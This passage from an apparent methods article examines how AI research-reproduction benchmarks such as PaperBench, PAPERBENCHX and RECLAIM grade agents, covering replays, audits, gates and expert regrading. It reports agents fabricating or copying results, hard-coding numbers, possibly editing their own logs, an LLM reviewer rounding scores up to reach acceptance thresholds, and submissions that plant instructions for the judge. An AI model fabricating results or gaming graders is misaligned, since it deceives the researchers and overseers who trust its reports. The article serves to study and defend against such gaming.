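The scores are low enough that moderate bias probably wouldn't change the verdicts. But the study measures whether agents can produce research worthy of a leading conference, which is harder than reproducing a known result. It can't show whether the agents could complete a less ambitious project, or how large the gap would be on a reproduction benchmark.

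### What to compare partial credit with

The effect of a faulty outcome check depends on how often agents truly succeed. The table uses CORE-Bench's rough estimate that a check recognises 81% of successful work. The last column also includes the assumption that the check passes 5% of failed work.

| True completion rate | Reported rate if the check only misses successes | Reported rate if it also passes 5% of failures |
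|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 9% |
| 50% | 41% | 43% |
| 95% | 77% | 77% |

Missed successes, like a judge's false fails, matter little when agents rarely succeed. Even if a check failed half of all good work, a reported completion rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 20%, which would explain only ten points of a gap such as Qiushi Engine's 72 points on AstaBench. Wrongly passed failures matter more for these agents, and they make the gap look too small. For agents that usually succeed, missed successes matter more and can account for most of the reported gap.

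A fair comparison would use the same runs for both scores and count ungraded runs separately from failures. The tolerance for a reproduced number should come from several runs of a trusted implementation on the hardware the agents use. Without such runs, reporting a range is better, such as 18% to 37% for RECLAIM, though errors by its auditor could change either figure.

Research without a known answer needs reviewers who can examine the code and logs and who know the field well enough to judge the question. Their verdicts vary, so a strict score from one reviewer shouldn't count as the truth. Two experts should independently review at least some of the work, and the sample should include good human work, since otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would appear accurate.

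Even a completion rate measured without error would not show whether a partial score includes unearned credit, because an agent can deserve credit for correct code without finishing the experiment. To check for unearned credit, experts need to grade the same requirements from the same files as the LLM judge and decide which requirements bring the agent closer to the result.

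## Grading designs that limit unearned credit

Expert regrading is slow, so benchmark developers also try to prevent unearned credit. They can restrict what counts as evidence, take some decisions away from the judge, or publish more than one number. Each measure addresses only some causes of inflation.

### Running the submission again

PaperBench's clean re-run prevents numbers the agent typed into a file from counting as results. UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* uses a stricter version. Its evaluator deletes the outputs the agent generated, resets the software environment, restores only the submitted package and runs the package's main script without internet access. Only files this replay produces count as evidence. A claim that a simulation converged needs a convergence record, and a reported measurement needs the raw output and the analysis behind it. The judge can use the agent's report to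 find a file, but not as a substitute for a missing one.

UniPat AI lists PaperBench among the benchmarks that lack this kind of verification. This is a little unfair because PaperBench's judge also sees no output files from before the clean run. The two benchmarks differ mainly in how they treat code, which PaperBench's judge grades without seeing it run. In one *PAPERBENCHX* task, which simulates an optical grating, one modeling requirement is that the grating in the simulation that ran has the six layers the paper specifies, so code that never runs earns no credit for that requirement.

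If untested code stops earning points, code and execution scores should move closer together. The published scores are weak evidence of this. UniPat AI's agents scored about the same on modeling and execution, whereas o1's execution score on PaperBench was only about a tenth of its code score. But UniPat AI's agents are more than a year newer than o1, and the tasks are different. A direct test would score the same submissions with and without the replay, and UniPat AI doesn't report one.

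A replay removes false passes that come from leftover or hand-typed results. It doesn't catch a script that writes the paper's number to a file, because the script will do that on any machine. It also doesn't stop people from misreading an average. On a task about a smartphone antenna, GPT-6 Astra scored 43.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 41.3%, although neither reproduced the paper's central result, which concerned how little signal the antenna reflects back. The points came from real simulations of other properties, so the replay correctly left them in place, but the scores don't show that either agent reproduced over 40% of the paper's finding.

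Replays can also take as long as the original work. For the 12 tasks UniPat AI has released, the time limits add up to 214 hours for the agents and 203 hours for replay and grading, though actual times may be shorter. PaperBench's re-runs were quick only because the agents' scripts did so little, and they will take longer as agents complete more of the experiments.

### Tracing each number to a run

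RECLAIM's auditor inspects the files and logs from the original run without repeating any experiments, which saves compute. If the files and logs don't settle a question, the auditor can write its own scoring program and apply it to the predictions the agent saved. This can expose a metric that the agent miscalculated or made up.

The rubric lists seven ways a number can be untrustworthy, such as a constant written into the code, a figure copied from the paper, or an easier test set than the paper's. An eighth category covers anything else. The auditor rates each problem as low, medium or high severity, and only a high rating triggers the automatic score of zero. The auditor raised 641 flags, and 53 runs had at least one of high severity. About two thirds of the flags (421) fell into the catch-all category, so a checker that looked only for the seven listed problems would have missed most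 of what the auditor recorded.

Salunkhe and colleagues score one shortcut according to whether the agent discloses it. Some authors release a file of their own results, and the task instructions tell agents to use released files. An agent that reads its answer from such a file gets zero if it presents the answer as its own measurement, and up to 4 out of 10 if it discloses the source. The distinction is reasonable as a judgement about honesty, but a run that discloses the source has still tested nothing about the paper. It can also score higher than an honest run that was training the right model when the machine failed, which gets a 3. Under this rule, unearned credit doesn't raise the reproduction rate, but it slightly raises the average mark.

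The audit also depends on a log of the agent's commands and steps, which the software keeps in a folder that the agent can edit. Nothing checks whether the agent has changed the log. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore tell the auditor to distrust the folder. Keeping a second copy where the agent can't reach it would be safer and would take almost no effort.

Tracing a number shows that a run happened, but the run may not have used the paper's method. If a paper states a value without a tolerance, RECLAIM accepts a result within 5% of that value. In the invented image classifier example, 5% of 75% is 3.75 points, so 71.25% would pass. The ordinary classifier, without the penalty, already averages about 71%. If its accuracy has a standard deviation of half a point between runs, nearly a third of its runs would pass. For 21 papers, RECLAIM instead tests whether the method beats a baseline, with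 no minimum margin. A penalty function that always returned zero would pass that test about half the time by chance. The auditor therefore also has to check the code against the paper, the task on which PaperBench's judge did worst.

Benchmark developers can also hide the target number. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) had agents reproduce parts of 15 PaperBench papers from two kinds of source material. A placeholder replaced the expected results in the task prompts, but the agents could still find published results in the source material, and agents fabricated results in three of the 30 runs. Hiding the published results completely would prevent copying, but it would also prevent agents from checking a rebuilt method against them, which the successful RECLAIM agents did.

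### Separating findings from grades

A judge can find a serious flaw and still give a high score. Liu and colleagues saw this when they tested an LLM reviewer on research packages made by converting PaperBench papers into linked files of claims, experiments, code and data. They planted the same five kinds of error in each of 23 packages. The reviewer had to list the problems it found and rate each package from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as whether the evidence supports the claims.

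| Planted error | Packages in which the reviewer found it |
|---|---|
| A claim cites an experiment that doesn't exist | 23 of 23 |
| A claim recommends an approach that the package records as a failure | 23 of 23 |
| A claim goes far beyond its evidence | 23 of 23 |
| A claim no longer says what would disprove it | 21 of 23 |
| An experiment points to a claim that doesn't exist | 5 of 23 |

The reviewer's scores did not reflect its findings. It marked the recommendation of a failed approach as critical in 22 packages, but did not lower the relevant rating as far as the rubric required. In 17 of the 23 packages, it rounded its overall average up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. For example, if the threshold is 3.8 and the six ratings are 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, the average is 3.67, so a reviewer that reports 3.8 accepts a package that should be rejected.

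Liu and colleagues suggest that LLMs should only list the problems and a program should work out the verdict from the list. This would make the rounding impossible. It wouldn't help with errors that the reviewer misses, and a reviewer could still soften a verdict by calling a critical flaw minor. The suggestion is plausible, but a fair test would need to compare computed verdicts with expert ones and include packages without planted errors. Grading submissions from agents may also differ from reviewing packages that researchers prepared.

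RECLAIM's program sets a score to zero for a serious breach, and cuts any score of 6 or more to 1 if the auditor reports no evidence that the code ran. A similar rule would have caught the cases in ResearchFlow-Eval where a judge gave full credit for claims it had marked as unmet. But RECLAIM's auditor still chooses the score from 0 to 10, and can see in its rubric that 8 counts as a reproduction. Rounding up could be one reason so many passing runs got exactly 8, though that is also the correct mark for a faithful run with minor faults. Regrading the same runs without telling the auditor the threshold would help show whether it rounds up.

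Programs can also do some of the searching for faults. In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026), 18 LLM judges reviewed packages of research output, eight with a planted fault and eight without. At least 16 judges flagged each fault that appeared as a contradiction, such as two different budgets. Only two noticed that a description of how the data was split was missing, and only one noticed a missing file of required measurements. A rule-based program caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. The test was small, though, and it is easy to write a rule for a known fault. None of the judges explicitly approved a faulty package, so the experiment shows that judges overlook omissions, not that they give false passes. PaperBench may reduce the problem by asking the judge about each requirement, so the judge doesn't have to notice omissions unprompted.

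*From Prose to Properties* (2026) uses a program to check claims against numbers. If a paper claims that one method beats another, the program compares the two figures and fails the claim if they contradict it. The program caught all 553 faults that the researchers planted in two research packages. The researchers kept only faults that made a claim false, so the result mainly confirms that the program compares numbers correctly. In this test, the program also took the reported numbers as given, so it would have accepted a well-formed table of invented results. Checks like this could replace an LLM judge on many result requirements, but judges already do fairly well on those.

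### Finer or coarser requirements

A detailed rubric gives the judge small questions with fairly clear answers, but it is expensive to write and to use. Starace and colleagues tested a pruned rubric, with one mark for each large branch, and it cut the cost of grading to a tenth. At PaperBench's usual price, that would reduce the cost of grading 20 papers from about $1,300 to $130.

One submission isn't enough to tell whether pruning is safe, which probably depends on how correlated the judge's mistakes are. Suppose a branch worth ten points has ten equal requirements, and the judge gets each one wrong 10% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the branch's score will typically be off by about one point. If the judge instead gives the whole branch a single mark that is typically off by 20%, the error is two points. But if the mistakes on separate requirements have a correlation of 0.3,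 the error from grading them separately rises to about 1.8 points, and the detailed rubric loses most of its advantage.

Whole-branch marks have other drawbacks. People and judges disagree most about partial marks, and a judge that adds up its impressions can round them towards a threshold. Pruning also hides which part of the work failed, so an expert checking a mark has to examine the whole branch.

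Very detailed rubrics can be unfair to agents. Liu and colleagues classified 8,921 requirements for 23 PaperBench papers by whether the paper contained the necessary information. Only 45.4% of all requirements and 37.3% of code requirements were fully specified. PaperBench's addenda supply some of the missing information, but an agent that makes a sensible choice about an unspecified detail may still fail a requirement. Detailed rubrics can therefore make some scores too low, even though easy requirements inflate others. *PAPERBENCHX* uses far shorter rubrics, with a median of 38 requirements per task, compared with an average of 416 in PaperBench. Building and checking each task still took about ten hours of doctoral-level work.

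Making a rubric longer or shorter doesn't automatically remove easy requirements. The most direct way to find them is to grade submissions that deserve no credit. Before UniPat AI accepts a task, it scores successful, partly successful and invalid attempts to check that the invalid ones don't earn credit for looking plausible. It also tests the graders with empty submissions and with reports that contain instructions to the judge.

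In the invented example, a submission with only a README and a configuration file would score 20%. The developers could delete those two requirements, or they could rescale other scores to start from 20%:

rescaled score = (score − 20) ÷ (100 − 20)

The unfinished agent's corrected score falls from 50% to 37.5%, which matches the three out of eight it scores without the two easy items. Testing a rubric this way takes little work, since someone only has to write a few bad submissions, but it finds only the weaknesses that person thinks of. It is less reliable when the judge is noisy, because a bad submission may earn its points from false passes instead of easy requirements. An expert would have to check which requirements the submission passed to know whether to rewrite the rubric or replace the judge.

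### Gates

By cancelling the credit for other requirements, a gate can limit points from easy requirements and false passes, but the choice of gate matters. Consider three submissions for the invented paper, graded on the original ten requirements by a judge that makes no mistakes about code:

- **Unfinished:** the agent has written most of the code, with a bug in the penalty, and has not trained a model.
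- **Near miss:** the agent has done everything correctly, but the classifier reaches 73% with the penalty instead of 75%, which is outside the tolerance.
- **Copied numbers:** the agent has submitted the unfinished code with a results file containing the paper's two accuracy figures.

| Rule | Unfinished | Near miss | Copied numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, and the judge trusts the results file | 50% | 90% | 70% |
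| Average after a clean re-run | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Clean re-run, and copying a number cancels all credit | 50% | 90% | 0% |
| Clean re-run, and no credit unless the 75% result matches | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A rule that withholds credit from dishonest work penalises only the agent that copied numbers. A stricter rule that gives no credit unless the agent reproduces the result removes every unearned point, but it gives a nearly perfect reproduction the same score as a fabricated one. The stricter rule would be sensible for a completion rate, but it discards too much information to be the only score.

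Gates also increase the points lost to a judge's false fails. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the requirements that submissions meet, a submission that meets an ordinary ten-point requirement loses half a point on average. If that requirement is a gate on all credit, the near-miss submission that would otherwise score 90% loses 4.5 points on average, because its score occasionally drops to zero. Developers should therefore reserve gates for requirements that a judge or program can check reliably.

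It is unclear how often RECLAIM's gate lowers the scores of honest runs. The published agreement between the auditor and human graders covers the "reproduced" verdict but not the high-severity flags. When the program overrides a score, it keeps the auditor's original mark in the record, so publishing both marks would show how much the gate lowers the average score. Experts could then check the runs that lost the most.

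UniPat AI avoids such large penalties. A submission with a missing file loses only the points for requirements that depend on that file, and the developers test this by corrupting one input and checking that unrelated requirements keep their credit. This limits the effect of a single grading error, but someone has to work out which requirements depend on each file, information that PaperBench's rubrics don't include.

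### What benchmarks should report

Publishing a completion rate next to the average makes the average harder to misread, and developers usually already have the data. Scores for each type of requirement show where the points came from. On one *PAPERBENCHX* task, about a device that couples light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit for execution but only 41.9% for validation. The overall score alone would not have shown that the simulations ran properly but gave the wrong results.

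Separate scores also let readers test whether success on subtasks predicts success on the whole task. In UniPat AI's experiments, 304 of 930 attempts scored at least 80% on both modeling and execution. Of these, 53 (17%) fully reproduced the result, compared with 27 (4%) of the other 626. Attempts with high subtask scores therefore succeeded more often, but most still failed. The link is partly arithmetic, because an attempt needs more than 90% overall to count as a full reproduction and the subtask points contribute to that total.

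Benchmarks should also publish how many requirements the judge could not decide. The judges in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* decided 179 of 288 cases and were right in 178 of them. They abstained or failed to return a verdict on the other 109. A benchmark that forced those 109 into passes or fails could have very different error rates.

The largest missing piece is a sample of current submissions graded by people. Suppose an LLM judge gives an agent 70% on equally weighted code requirements. Experts regrade 100 random passes and find that 15 are wrong, then regrade 100 random fails and find that five are wrong. The corrected score is:

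0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.61

The score falls from 70% to 61%, plus or minus about five points if the errors are independent. Grading 200 random requirements without the judge's verdicts would give a margin of about seven points, so the verdicts add some precision. The requirements the experts regraded also give the judge's false-pass rate, if the calculation accounts for the different shares of passes and fails they regraded.

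PaperBench limits expert grading to 15 minutes per requirement, so 200 requirements would take an expert at most 50 hours. At $100 an hour, that is up to $5,000 per agent, almost four times the cost of having o3-mini grade one attempt at each of the 20 papers. The experts should grade without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the sample should cover as many papers as possible because mistakes within a paper tend to be correlated.

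Letting the judge choose which scores people check takes less expert time. RECLAIM's auditor rates its confidence in each score, and when the rating is below 0.6 it has to name the file that a person should open. This directs people to doubtful cases, but it misses mistakes that the auditor makes confidently. The OmniStepBench judge gave full marks for a file that didn't exist, and a judge that makes that kind of mistake may not report any doubt. Some of the scores that people check therefore need to be chosen at random.
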